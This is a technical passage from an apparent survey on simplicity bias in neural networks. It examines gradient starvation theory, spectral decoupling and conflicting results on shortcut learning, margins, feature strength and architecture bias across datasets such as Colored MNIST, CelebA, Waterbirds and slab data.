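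However, Fel and colleagues calculated complexity from the trained layers, so the score doesn't show which features were easy at the start. The complexity of the most important 1% of features fell during training as they became readable at earlier layers. Some features may therefore be simple partly because the network relies on them. But Fel and colleagues assume that each layer makes features as linearly readable as possible, which they acknowledge is clearly false early in training. The score may overstate complexity at that stage, so some of the apparent simplification could come from the measure itself.

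## Which notion gradient starvation depends on

Gradient starvation occurs under cross-entropy when one feature already lets a network classify its examples confidently, which leaves little gradient for learning another. It can explain why a network neglects a hard feature after learning an easy one, but not which feature is easy. Between them, the two papers that developed the theory use three criteria for ease: how often a feature occurs, whether a simple boundary can separate the data, and the size of a singular value.

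### Frequency

Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced the term in 2018 for features that differ in frequency. In their model, every example of one class contains a feature x₁, and a share q of these examples also contains x₂. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one identifies the class wherever it appears. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − ε of belonging to it. They prove that the network's confidence in an input containing only x₂ is then at most

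1/(1 + exp(−q·log((1 − ε)/ε))).

If the required confidence is 99.99%, this limit is 72% when x₂ occurs in 10% of the class and 52%, barely better than guessing, when x₂ occurs in 1%.

Examples with both features increase the two weights equally. Examples without x₂ increase only the weight for x₁, and by more per example, because the network is less confident about them. The weight for x₁ therefore grows at least 1/q times as fast as the weight for x₂. The proof also assumes that the weight for x₁ starts at least 1/q times as large.

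Frequency determines which feature dominates, but competition between the features causes most of the shortfall in learning the weaker one. In a linear version of the problem with zero starting weights and q at 10%, confidence in x₂ alone is about 66% when confidence in x₁ alone reaches 99.99%. Without x₁ in the data, the same amount of training would bring confidence in x₂ to 99.9%.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also brightened the dogs and darkened the cats in a set of photographs. A standard network trained on these reached 100% accuracy on test images altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They attribute the gap to frequency, because brightness separated the classes in every training image while whiskers and other details appeared in fewer. But brightness also affects every pixel and has a nearly linear relation to the label, so the experiment shows that the network relied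 heavily on a shortcut, but not that frequency was the cause.

### A small shift in the data

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped classes in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly so that a line could separate the classes with a margin of 0.1, the network relied on only the horizontal coordinate. None of longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or Adam restored the curved boundary.

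The shift made the horizontal coordinate sufficient by itself to separate the classes, which is a change in predictivity. Neither coordinate became much larger or more frequent, and the network could separate both versions of the data with a curve, so the task was already solvable before the shift. The resulting boundary ran very close to the training points, although a curved one would have stayed further away, so a wide input-space margin can't explain the network's choice.

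Later papers use the term more broadly. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) applies it to networks that combine text and images, where the less noisy modality suppresses the other. The two share a prediction error, so once text has reduced that error, little gradient reaches the image encoder. The mechanism is the original one, but here "easy" means less noisy.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) instead uses the term to mean that the loss curves much more sharply along syntactic directions of the weights than along semantic ones. The argument approximates the loss as quadratic, and on a quadratic loss, gradient descent with a fixed learning rate reduces the error along each direction independently. Semantics would therefore be learned slowly even if syntax were absent, so the two differ in learning speed but don't compete.

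### Directions, strengths and responses

The formal theory of Pezeshki and colleagues replaces visible features with kernel directions. It assumes the NTK regime, in which the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Each training example then has a fixed list of gradient features, which say how much each weight affects the output on that example. Let Φ be the matrix with one such list per row, and let Y be the diagonal matrix of the labels, +1 or −1. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, here

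YΦ = USVᵀ.

Each column of V is a kernel direction, a weighted combination of gradient features. Its strength is its singular value s, on the diagonal of S. The matching column of U gives the direction's weight in each example, multiplied by that example's label. If all the entries in that column of U are positive, the direction points towards the right class in every example.

The network's response to direction j is

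zⱼ = Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ·yᵢf(xᵢ),

which adds up the output margins of all the examples, each weighted by the direction's entry for that example. Direction 1 starves direction 2 if the final response to direction 2 falls when the squared strength of direction 1 rises and U stays the same. This definition compares the final solutions for different datasets. A feature that the network learns late but fully is not starved in this sense, although it would count as starved in the 2018 paper if training stopped early enough.

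The definition requires weight decay because cross-entropy on separable data has no minimum at finite weights. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore add (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of weights and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

### The dual problem and the theorem

Gradient descent on this loss is hard to solve directly, so Pezeshki and colleagues rewrite the problem with one variable per training example. For an output margin m, the cross-entropy loss log(1 + exp(−m)) equals the maximum of H(g) − gm over g between 0 and 1, where H(g) = −g log g − (1 − g) log(1 − g). The maximum is at g = 1/(1 + exp(m)). This value scales the example's effect on the weights, so we can call it the example's gradient weight.

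For fixed gradient weights, the best θ is the sum of the examples' gradient features, each multiplied by its label and gradient weight, divided by λ. Substituting this into the loss leaves a maximisation over the gradient weights alone. Gradient ascent on that problem follows

dgᵢ/dt = η[log((1 − gᵢ)/gᵢ) − (1/λ)·Σⱼ Kᵢⱼgⱼ], with K = US²Uᵀ.

K is the NTK matrix with each entry multiplied by the labels of the two examples. If two examples have a positive entry in K, then learning one raises the output margin of the other and lowers its gradient weight. These dual dynamics don't follow the same path as ordinary training, but they end at the same solution, where

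zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ)·Σᵢ Uᵢⱼgᵢ.

A direction's final response thus depends on its own strength and on the gradient weights that remain in the examples containing it.

The theorem considers two directions, with s₁ > s₂, and the matrix

U = [√(1 − δ²), −δ; δ, √(1 − δ²)],

where the semicolon separates the rows and δ is a small positive number that couples the directions. It concludes that the response to direction 2 falls as s₁² rises. The proof simplifies the dual equation by assuming that λ is much smaller than the squared strengths, and keeps only terms proportional to δ. Pezeshki and colleagues expect the same reasoning to hold for each pair of directions in larger problems, but the calculation covers only two.

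### Two training examples

The smallest case of the theorem has two training examples, A and B. With δ = 0.3, A consists mostly of the strong direction and B mostly of the weak one. In a linear model with strengths of 10 and 2, for example, the inputs multiplied by their labels are (9.54, −0.60) for A and (3.00, 1.91) for B. The strong direction points towards the right class in both examples, but the weak one points slightly towards the wrong class in A.

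The kernel matrix has the entries

K_AA = (1 − δ²)s₁² + δ²s₂²

K_BB = δ²s₁² + (1 − δ²)s₂²

K_AB = δ√(1 − δ²)·(s₁² − s₂²).

The last entry couples the examples, and it is zero for any δ when the strengths are equal. Starvation therefore occurs in this model only when the strengths differ and the examples mix the directions.

The table gives the exact solution of the dual equation, without the theorem's approximations, for a weight decay of 1 and s₂² = 4.

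| s₁² | K_AB | Gradient weight of A | Gradient weight of B | Response to strong direction | Response to weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1.31 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 3.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 27.5 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 4.88 | 0.48 |

As the strong direction grows, B's output margin rises from 1.04 to 1.92, and the weak direction's share of that margin falls from 62% to 24%. B's gradient weight halves, which leaves less gradient for the weak direction. The effect is modest in this example, since multiplying s₁² by 25 lowers the response to the weak direction by only 30%.

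Pezeshki and colleagues ran a similar test with two examples and a stronger coupling of δ = 0.6. They kept s₂ at 2 and raised s₁ from 2 to 6, and the response to the weaker direction fell each time. This is the most direct test of the theorem because it changes strength without changing U.

### A strong direction that is sometimes wrong

The conclusion reverses if δ is negative. The strong direction then points towards the right class in A and the wrong class in B. This makes B harder to classify, so B keeps a larger gradient weight and the network uses the weak direction more. With δ = −0.3 and the other settings unchanged, the response to the weak direction rises from 1.31 to 1.32 to 1.34 as s₁² increases from 4 to 16 to 100.

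This matters for shortcuts, which are usually wrong in some training examples. When the earlier four-point data has a core feature of size 1 and a shortcut of size 10 that is right 90% of the time, the strong kernel direction is almost the same as the shortcut. Its squared strength is about 101 per example, compared with 0.36 for the weak direction, but it points towards the wrong class in the minority of examples where the shortcut is wrong. With ten examples and a weight decay of 1, making the strong direction stronger again slightly increases the exact solution's response to the weak direction.

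A shortcut with exceptions can still delay learning of the core feature, as the earlier parity experiments showed. The theorem doesn't explain that delay, because it concerns the final solution and because the strong direction always predicts the correct label in its two-example model.

### Which changes to the data affect strength

Multiplying Φ by Y changes only the signs of its rows, so YΦ has the same singular values as Φ. Reversing any of the labels therefore leaves all the strengths unchanged. Labels affect the theory only through U, which shows whether a direction points towards the right class.

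The table shows how several changes affect a feature's squared strength in a linear model when the feature is orthogonal to the rest of the input and so has its own kernel direction.

| Change | Effect on squared strength |
|---|---|
| Triple the feature's magnitude | 9 times as large |
| Include nine copies of the feature | 9 times as large |
| Include the feature in nine times as many examples | 9 times as large |
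| Add spread of variance v to a feature of magnitude m | grows from m² to m² + v per example |
| Move every example by 5% of the feature's typical size | changes by at most about 10% |
| Reverse some labels | none |

Strength therefore covers signal magnitude, redundancy and frequency, and the 2018 notion is a special case of it. Lim and colleagues derive an eigenvalue that combines magnitude and frequency in the same way.

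Noise that spreads out a feature's values within a class makes the feature less reliable but increases its strength, which is the opposite of what the noise account of ease would suggest. A coordinate of pure noise can even have the greatest strength if its values vary enough. Its column of U then has both positive and negative entries, and strength alone doesn't show that the direction is useless.

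A feature's nonlinearity affects its strength through the kernel. Suppose there are two inputs, each either 1 or -1, with all four combinations equally common. A linear kernel gives a single input a positive strength and XOR a strength of zero. Hermann and colleagues use a kernel for two-layer ReLU networks in which the similarity of two points is 2 if they are identical, 2/π if they differ in one input and 0 if they are opposite. Under that kernel, XOR has 36% of the squared strength of a single input. Strength can therefore rank features by nonlinearity, but the ranking comes from the choice of network, not from the theory of starvation.

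The bound in the table holds because moving n points by at most d changes each singular value of a linear model's data matrix by at most d√n. A small shift can therefore make data separable while barely changing the strengths. With the theorem's weight decay, a final solution exists whether or not the data are separable, which also removes the sharp distinction between the two cases. The crescents example illustrates how a sufficient feature can suppress another, but the theorem doesn't explain why a small shift should matter so much.

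Pezeshki and colleagues tracked two kernel directions in that example. After the shift, the response to one rose and the response to the other fell. This fits the idea of starvation but doesn't test the definition, because the strengths were almost fixed and the shift also changed how well the horizontal coordinate agreed with the labels.

### Does strength confuse predictivity with availability?

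Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength "confounds predictivity and availability". As a claim about the formula, this is wrong, because strength contains no information about the labels. A feature that predicts the label correctly in every example can have the same strength as one that does so in only half of them.

But the objection is partly right in practice, because changing a feature's predictivity often changes the inputs too. In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, where the class means are ±μ, a feature's average squared value is 1 + μ². Raising its predictivity from 50% to 90% raises μ from 0 to 1.28 and multiplies the average squared value by 2.6, even if its amplification stays the same. Varying a feature's predictivity in these data would therefore also vary its strength.

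The formula for the response zⱼ multiplies squared strength by a sum that depends on U, and therefore on agreement with the labels. Because the response combines strength and agreement, a network's final response to a direction can't be read as a measure of availability.

### Two features in one direction

The theorem has a more serious limit when features are redundant. Suppose a linear model receives two ±1 features. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut equals it in a fraction p of the examples. The kernel directions are then the sum and the difference of the two features, so neither direction corresponds to the core feature or the shortcut alone. The directions' squared strengths per example are 2p for the sum and 2(1 − p) for the difference, or 1.8 and 0.2 when p is 90%.

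When p reaches 100%, the difference is always zero and only one direction remains. The same happens whenever all the features are exactly proportional to the label. For example, if every input is y times (3, 1), the single direction is (3, 1)/√10, with a squared strength of 10 per example. As shown earlier, gradient descent from zero weights gives the larger feature 90% of the output, but this split is within one kernel direction. The theorem describes how one direction affects another, so it doesn't apply to the competition between these two features.

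Many people picture simplicity bias this way, with two features that both predict the label perfectly and a network that prefers the larger one. In the linear model, the larger feature doesn't starve the smaller one. Their contributions grow in a constant nine-to-one ratio from the first step, and the growth of both slows together as the model classifies the examples more confidently.

Hermann and colleagues' kernel analysis gives a similar result. In the limit where the features in their artificial data have almost no spread, the linear kernel has a single nonzero eigenvalue, a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂², where a is a feature's amplification and μ is its mean. This eigenvalue combines the two features, so we can't use it to rank them.

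Hermann and colleagues approximate the kernel of a ReLU network by a quadratic function and find that its two nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Equal strengths remove the coupling in the theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues, so the theorem predicts no starvation. Yet Hermann and colleagues prove that this approximate network is more sensitive to the more amplified of two equally predictive features. This preference must therefore have another source in their model.

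Real images lie between these cases. Their features vary within each class, and the NTK of a deep network can assign different directions to colour and shape even when both determine the label. But applying the theorem requires calculating those directions first. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, for example, reports that networks learn either from a few low-frequency components of an image or from many high-frequency ones, and attributes this to starvation of the high-frequency gradients. That explanation is plausible, but the theorem would support it only if the two groups of components matched separate kernel directions with unequal strengths.

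### What spectral decoupling changes

Pezeshki and colleagues derived spectral decoupling, the output penalty discussed under margin, from this theory. It replaces weight decay with a penalty of (λ/2)·f(x)² on each example. In the dual equation, the strengths then cancel:

dgᵢ/dt = η[log((1 − gᵢ)/gᵢ) − gᵢ/λ].

Each example's gradient weight is independent of the others. If the network has enough kernel directions to set each training output separately, every example ends with the same gradient weight and the same output margin m. The response to a direction is then m times the sum of its column in U, so it no longer depends on the direction's strength, only on its overall agreement with the labels.

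In the example with A and B, a penalty of λ = 0.25 gives both examples an output margin of 1.04. The responses are 1.31 and 0.68 for all three values of s₁², the same as in the table's equal-strength row. For the redundant features in y·(3, 1), however, the penalty changes only the size of the output. When training starts from zero weights, the larger feature still contributes 90% of the output, because the data have only one direction and there is nothing to decouple.

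Pezeshki and colleagues also give a simpler intuition for the penalty. A network can lower the loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. The first option makes the network overconfident on examples it has already learned, and the penalty discourages this overconfidence.

### Results on Colored MNIST

Pezeshki and colleagues used a version of Colored MNIST in which the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels wrong. Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. They trained a small fully connected network on the two training environments pooled together.

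| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding features whose relation to the label is stable, requires information about which environment each image comes from. Spectral decoupling reached about the same accuracy without this information.

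The decoupled network, which was trained with the penalty, still learned the colour shortcut, since it and the ordinary network both scored 9.4% on blank images that contained only the reversed colour. But the ordinary network's predictions were almost completely confident, while the decoupled network's were much less so. The digits' shape could therefore override colour in the decoupled network when both were visible. This supports the claim that limiting confidence lets a network use a second feature.

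The result is weaker evidence for the theorem itself. Colour matches the label in about 85% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%, so the best predictor for the training data follows colour whenever the two disagree. That predictor would score about 10% on the test set. The decoupled network followed shape in most images where the two disagreed, and it was less accurate on the training data than a predictor using colour alone. If colour and shape matched separate kernel directions, removing the effect of strength should have favoured colour, because colour agrees with the labels more often.

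The test accuracy is high partly because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test environment. They say the results show only that spectral decoupling can provide control over which features a network learns. In their best setting, they turned the penalty on after 450 steps of ordinary training. Neither network used weight decay, which the theorem requires, and neither was in the NTK regime.

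### Results on CelebA

The second main test was classifying hair colour in CelebA. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images, and a network that associates blond hair with women performs badly on this group. With a ResNet-50, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%.

Pezeshki and colleagues used a modified penalty, (λ/2)·(f(x) − γ)², which pulls the output towards a target γ instead of zero. They chose λ and γ separately for each class because one class was more than five times as common as the other. This gave them four settings, which they tuned for the best worst-group accuracy, and the chosen targets were 0.44 and 2.5. Part of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for class imbalance instead of starvation.

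A later comparison supports this suspicion. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky, Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) used the same type of network but tuned ordinary training more thoroughly, and reached 79.7% on the worst CelebA group. When they sampled the two classes equally often, accuracy rose to 82.9%, almost the same as with spectral decoupling. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy, as in the original experiment, so most of the gap between 40% and 83% can't be credited to the penalty.

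Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested spectral decoupling independently in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. On CelebA, it raised the average accuracy across the four groups from 80.3% to 88.6%, the highest of the eight methods compared. However, they ran each method only once on this dataset, and the methods that did better on blond hair generally did worse on other hair. They interpret this as predictions shifting towards the rare class, which could happen without the network learning any new feature.

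They also built a harder dataset, Biased MNIST, in which seven properties, including the digit's colour, its position and the background texture, each match the digit in 70% of the training images. On images without these correlations, spectral decoupling reached 41.3% accuracy, compared with 42.0% for ordinary training. Another method reached 56.6%, so the network could have learned more about the digits than it did with spectral decoupling. If starvation by stronger features were the main obstacle, and spectral decoupling removed it as the theory predicts, accuracy should have improved here too.

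Even a clear improvement wouldn't show that strength is the cause, because the same penalty also evens out the output margins, and Puli and colleagues argue for uniform margins on grounds that don't depend on unequal kernel directions. An experiment could separate the explanations by changing the strengths while holding U fixed, as in the two-example test, but in a network large enough to have recognisable features.

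## Claims that conflict because they use different notions

Two studies of similar networks can reach opposite conclusions about simplicity bias because they define an easy feature differently or measure different results of training. These differences account for much of the disagreement about linear models, margins, complex features and network architecture.

### Linear models and the stronger feature

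Hermann and colleagues prove that ReLU networks are biased towards the more amplified of two features and that linear networks are not. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model can rely more on a shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut's magnitude is large enough. Both define ease as signal magnitude, but they measure different outcomes. Hermann and colleagues calculate how much a network's predictions would change if one feature were larger or smaller, while Puli and colleagues compare how much each feature contributes to the trained model's output.

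Their theorems concern very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained on their artificial data with almost no spread. Feature i has class means of ±μᵢ and an amplification of aᵢ. They multiply one feature's amplification by a factor b and calculate the alignment between the old and new predictions, which is 1 when the two are proportional. The network's sensitivity to a feature is the derivative of this alignment at b = 1. If the first derivative is the same size for both features, they compare the second derivatives, and so on until they find a difference.

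Theorem 3 shows no difference at any order in a linear network. The linear kernel has only one eigenfunction in this setting, so every prediction is a multiple of the same function. Rescaling a feature changes the multiple, which doesn't affect the alignment. Recalculating the eigenfunction for the rescaled data wouldn't create a difference either. With almost no spread, the data lie at two opposite points, where any two linear models that classify correctly make proportional predictions.

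The theorem therefore doesn't show that a linear network uses the two features equally. If z₁ and z₂ are the features' values before amplification, the proof gives a prediction proportional to

a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂.

If two features are equally predictive and have amplifications of 3 and 1, their weights are in a ratio of nine to one, as in the earlier example of two redundant features. This predictor would get about 0.89 on the reliance score that Hermann and colleagues use in their experiments, and an ideal classifier would get 0.

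A ReLU network's approximate kernel has two eigenfunctions, so rescaling a feature can change their mixture. The first eight derivatives are still the same size for both features. The ninth derivatives, ζ₁ and ζ₂, differ (Theorem 4):

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

So the network is more sensitive, in this sense, to the feature with the larger product aμ. If two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one has the larger product. To match a feature that is 90% predictive, an 85% predictive feature must be amplified 1.24 times as much, and a 60% predictive feature 5.1 times as much.

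The difference is real, but it is weak evidence about reliance. In this model, the alignment depends only on the angle θ by which rescaling turns the class mean, and for small angles it is about 1 − θ⁸/512. Suppose the class mean is (3, 1). Halving the larger feature turns it by 15 degrees, and halving the smaller one turns it by 9. Increasing a feature by 50% instead reverses the order, with a turn of 6 degrees for the larger feature and 8 for the smaller. Even the 15-degree turn lowers the alignment by only about five parts in a hundred million. The part of the ReLU network's prediction that reverses when the input reverses is identical to the linear network's whole prediction, with the same nine-to-one weights.

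Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by fitting kernel models to 50 examples, and the sensitivities had the predicted signs even with the exact ReLU kernel. This supports their formula for sensitivity, but not the claim that sensitivity measures how much a model relies on a feature. Their experiments with networks are better evidence of reliance because they measure which feature the networks' decisions follow.

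Linear models showed little bias in those experiments, but the theorem doesn't explain why. As noted earlier, the likely reason is that amplifying a feature shrinks its weight in the best solution without changing the predictions. This holds for squared error, which Hermann and colleagues used, and for the logistic loss, which has a minimum at finite weights because the classes overlap. For example, when both features have a predictivity of 90% and a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in some of these data, the best output under the logistic loss is 1.6z₁ + 1.6z₂ at any amplification.

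The argument fails for the logistic loss on separable data, because gradient descent then approaches the maximum-margin solution. That solution depends on the length of the weight vector, which rescaling affects. A feature of magnitude a needs a weight of u/a to contribute u to the output, so larger features need less weight. If two features are redundant and one is 64 times as large as the other, the larger one supplies 99.98% of the output.

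Separability allows a feature's magnitude to affect the limit of training, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In the four-point data of Nagarajan and colleagues, the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut zero weight, whatever the shortcut's magnitude. Puli and colleagues get a different result because their data also contain noise that the model can use to memorise the examples where the shortcut fails.

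Magnitude can also matter on overlapping data if training includes weight decay or stops early. At an amplification ratio of 32, a linear model learns the smaller feature roughly a thousand times more slowly. This may be why Hermann and colleagues call linear models only "relatively unbiased".

The results of the two groups are therefore compatible. It is still an open question how much bias nonlinearity adds on separable data, where linear models can already favour large features. The experiments with overlapping classes can't answer this. The question matters in practice because large image networks often fit their training data perfectly.

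### Maximising margin or sacrificing it

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to gradient descent's tendency to maximise the margin, whereas Shah and colleagues report that networks rely on a simple feature even when this leaves a much smaller margin than the data allow. Puli and colleagues use linear data, for which the input space and the feature space are the same. Shah and colleagues measure the margin in the input space of nonlinear networks, where the two spaces differ.

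One dataset shows how both claims can hold for the same network. As in the earlier theorems, the first coordinate equals the label (±1), and each of the m others is a 3-slab with values 0 and ±1. A threshold on the first coordinate is a distance of 1 from every example. But examples with opposite labels are √(4 + m) apart, so a boundary halfway between the classes would be √(4 + m)/2 from every example. That distance is 1.12 with one slab and 3.64 with 49.

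Under the conditions of Morwani and colleagues' theorem, a very wide ReLU network learns the threshold on the first coordinate. With 49 slabs, it therefore has the largest possible output margin for its total weight, but its decision boundary is 73% closer to the data in input space than it could be.

The two margins differ because the distance to the boundary is roughly the output margin divided by the steepness of the output near the boundary. The limit on total weight favors hidden units that respond strongly for their size, rather than a gentle slope. As shown earlier, a hidden unit separates the classes about three times as strongly with the linear coordinate as with a slab. The final network needs only two kinds of hidden unit, one for each class, and both depend only on the linear coordinate.

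The two groups also consider different failures. The networks in the slab experiments fail under small changes to the input, which a wide input-space margin protects against. The linear model fails when the shortcut is reversed, which is a much larger change. In the earlier example with a shortcut of magnitude 100, the maximum-margin classifier's boundary is about 5 units from its training examples, but reversing the shortcut moves an example by 200.

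Rewarding distance directly doesn't fully solve the first problem. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features. A classifier that used all 20 would have a margin of about 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slabs would have a margin of 0.30. Adversarial training led networks to combine several of the simpler 5-slabs, but they still used none of the more complex 7-slabs.

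The remaining disagreement is about when a network's reliance on the simple feature becomes fixed, because the theorem of Shah and colleagues covers only early training and the theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers only the limit of training.

An experiment with unusual starting weights suggests that the network's early state and the remaining loss both matter. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly from 7-slabs, replaced a slab it didn't use with a linear coordinate, and continued training. The network began to use the linear coordinate too, although it didn't need to. They suggest that the loss remaining at the start may have caused this, which is consistent with the loss never reaching zero. But the network also kept using slabs, so its early state still had an effect. When they started from a mixture in which at least half of the weights came from a random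 network, the trained network relied only on the linear coordinate.

### Complex features that networks ignore or learn

Shah and colleagues conclude that networks can completely ignore complex features that predict the label. Qiu and colleagues find that networks eventually learn a complex core feature even when a simpler shortcut agrees with it in 99% of examples. Both groups define complexity in terms of nonlinearity, though Shah and colleagues count linear pieces and Qiu and colleagues use parities and staircases. Both also measure how much networks rely on a feature, so a difference in the outcome measured can't fully explain the conflict.

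One difference between the slab and parity experiments is whether the simple feature alone can classify every example correctly. In most of the slab experiments it can, so the complex features can't reduce the number of errors. In the parity experiments, the shortcut is wrong on some examples, and those examples keep producing a gradient for the core feature.

Du's four-class experiment lies between these two cases, because the digit determines only part of the label, a design Du calls "imbalanced label coupling". The trained network behaves like a decision tree, using the digit to narrow the label to two classes and the photograph to choose between them.

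The network learned only part of what the photograph showed. Because each digit was paired with one vehicle and one animal, the network could still tell vehicles from animals but had lost much of its ability to tell cats from dogs.

Du also reversed the roles, so that the digit determined the label and the photograph only narrowed the options. The network then followed the digit in 99.2% of test images and made almost no use of the photograph. When he paired digits with simple patches, each black with one white corner, the digit became the complex feature. If the digit determined the label, the network first used the patch to narrow the options, but if the patch determined the label, the network ignored the digit completely. Whether a feature is simple or complex can therefore depend on which feature it is paired with.

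The networks of Shah and colleagues ignored the slabs even when the linear coordinate could classify only 95% of examples, so whether the simple feature is enough on its own doesn't fully explain the conflict. The table compares the four cases.

| Competing features | What the simple feature leaves undecided | Training examples | Final use of the complex feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate and slabs (Shah and colleagues) | Nothing | Fixed set | None |
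| Noisy linear coordinate and 7-slabs (Shah and colleagues) | 5% of labels | Fixed set of 40,000 | None |
| Digit and photograph (Du) | A choice between two classes | Fixed set | Choosing within the pair |
| Short and long parities (Qiu and colleagues) | 10% of labels in a typical run | Fresh examples | Dominant |

Memorisation of the exceptions could explain the second row. Qiu and colleagues partly support this, reporting that slower learning of the core feature led to worse performance on limited datasets. But in Shah and colleagues' slab experiments, networks trained with stronger weight decay stopped memorising the exceptions and still didn't use the slabs. Their training and test accuracy both stayed at 95% after 10 million updates. Strong weight decay may also have made the slabs harder to learn, though, so training the same networks on fresh examples would be a better test.

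Reliance and decodability can also differ for the same network. Last-layer retraining fits only a new final layer, on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so any improvement comes from information the network had already computed.

Qiu and colleagues explain the improvement with a model in which the core feature contributes c to the output in the right direction, and the shortcut contributes s in whichever direction it indicates. If the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when

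p/(1 + exp(c + s)) = (1 − p)/(1 + exp(c − s)).

When p is 0.9, the best value of s is 2.2 for c = 0, 1.6 for c = 1 and 1.3 for c = 2. At c = 1, the output on an exception is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which gives the wrong label. The network gets every exception wrong until c reaches about 1.4. On balanced data, where p is 0.5, the best value of s is zero, so retraining the last layer corrects all the exceptions as soon as c is positive.

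This explains why a network can seem to have ignored a feature it has partly learned. It also fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that retraining helped most early in training. They observed that the new layer mainly reduced the weights on units that carried the shortcut, which worked because few units carried both features.

Retraining can't restore distinctions that the network never computed. In Du's four-class experiment, it recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. With a perfectly correlated shortcut, Kirichenko and colleagues could still read clothing and digits from the network but not vehicles. The remaining disagreement is therefore about features that training never requires. Only some of these persist in the network's activations, and neither their predictivity nor the success of the simple feature predicts which ones.

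### Comparing the bias of two architectures

Hermann and colleagues find more shortcut bias in deeper networks than in shallower ones, and more in nonlinear networks than in linear ones. Shah and colleagues find an extreme bias that is the same across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and across four activation functions and three optimisers.

The shuffling test that Shah and colleagues use can't rank these networks by degree of bias, because they all reached its limit. Any two networks biased enough to ignore the complex features would give the same result, even if one were more biased than the other. Hermann and colleagues use a graded score and let the easy feature become less predictive, which can reveal smaller differences.

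The random rotation in the slab data also removes much of what distinguishes the architectures. A convolutional network benefits when neighbouring inputs are related, and a recurrent network benefits when the order of the inputs matters. Neither condition holds after a random rotation, so architectures that behave similarly on these data may still behave differently on photographs or text.

Even a graded score ranks by only one notion of ease. The depth result concerns features that differ in magnitude, with the shortcut amplified 64 times. It doesn't show that deeper networks more strongly prefer linear features or features with little noise. In Paren's experiments, the transformer was more sensitive than the MLP to a parity's length but less sensitive to its noise, so which counts as more biased towards simplicity depends on whether simplicity is measured by length or by noise.

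The choice of outcome can also reverse a comparison. Lampinen and colleagues found that ResNets learned colour faster than shape but represented shape more strongly. Comparing ResNets with other networks by learning speed could lead to a different conclusion from comparing their activations.

A more useful comparison would measure how much less predictive the easy feature can be before a network stops preferring it. Suppose the hard feature always predicts the label correctly. One network might switch to it when the easy feature's predictivity falls below 95%, and another only when it falls below 80%. The second network is more biased toward the easy feature for this pair. Repeating the test with pairs that differ in magnitude, noise or nonlinearity would show whether the ranking is general.

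Such a comparison also has to separate preference from ability, because a network that can't learn the hard feature even when it is the only one available will rely on the easy feature whatever its preferences. Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and confirmed that their networks learned the slabs. Training time matters too. Hermann and colleagues trained their vector networks for 100 epochs with the same default settings, so networks of different depths may have been at different stages of learning.

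Once these choices are explicit, the disagreement is about evidence rather than definitions. Depth increases bias towards large signals in one family of artificial data, but it is an open question whether depth also increases bias towards features that are easy in other senses.

### An audit of four datasets

Many of these disputes rely on a few datasets, most of which have features that differ on several notions of ease at once. MNIST-CIFAR, which stacks images of digits and vehicles, gives each feature the same number of pixels but doesn't match their contrast or variety. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with other digits, and with airplanes and ships, and got the same result. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one pair of classes, but each new pair has the same confounds.

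Colored MNIST is even less controlled, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels. In the version Pezeshki and colleagues used, colour also predicts the training labels better than shape does. Neither feature separates the labels completely, so their margins can't be compared.

In the standard Waterbirds data, the bird always determines the label and the background doesn't match the label in 5% of examples, so the bird is more predictive. The background usually covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues changed the backgrounds in several ways, with at least 500 training runs for each. Blurring the background made networks rely more on the bird, so fine detail must be part of what makes backgrounds easy to use. But blurring removes information as well as contrast, so it doesn't isolate one notion of ease.

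The slab data are the best controlled, though the control is weaker for the linear coordinate than for the slabs. Every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and the closest examples to a threshold are always 0.1 away. But the average distance to the nearest threshold is 0.55 for the linear coordinate and 0.17 for a 5-slab, and the average squared coordinate values are 0.37 and 0.20. The linear coordinate therefore has an advantage in magnitude as well as in linearity.

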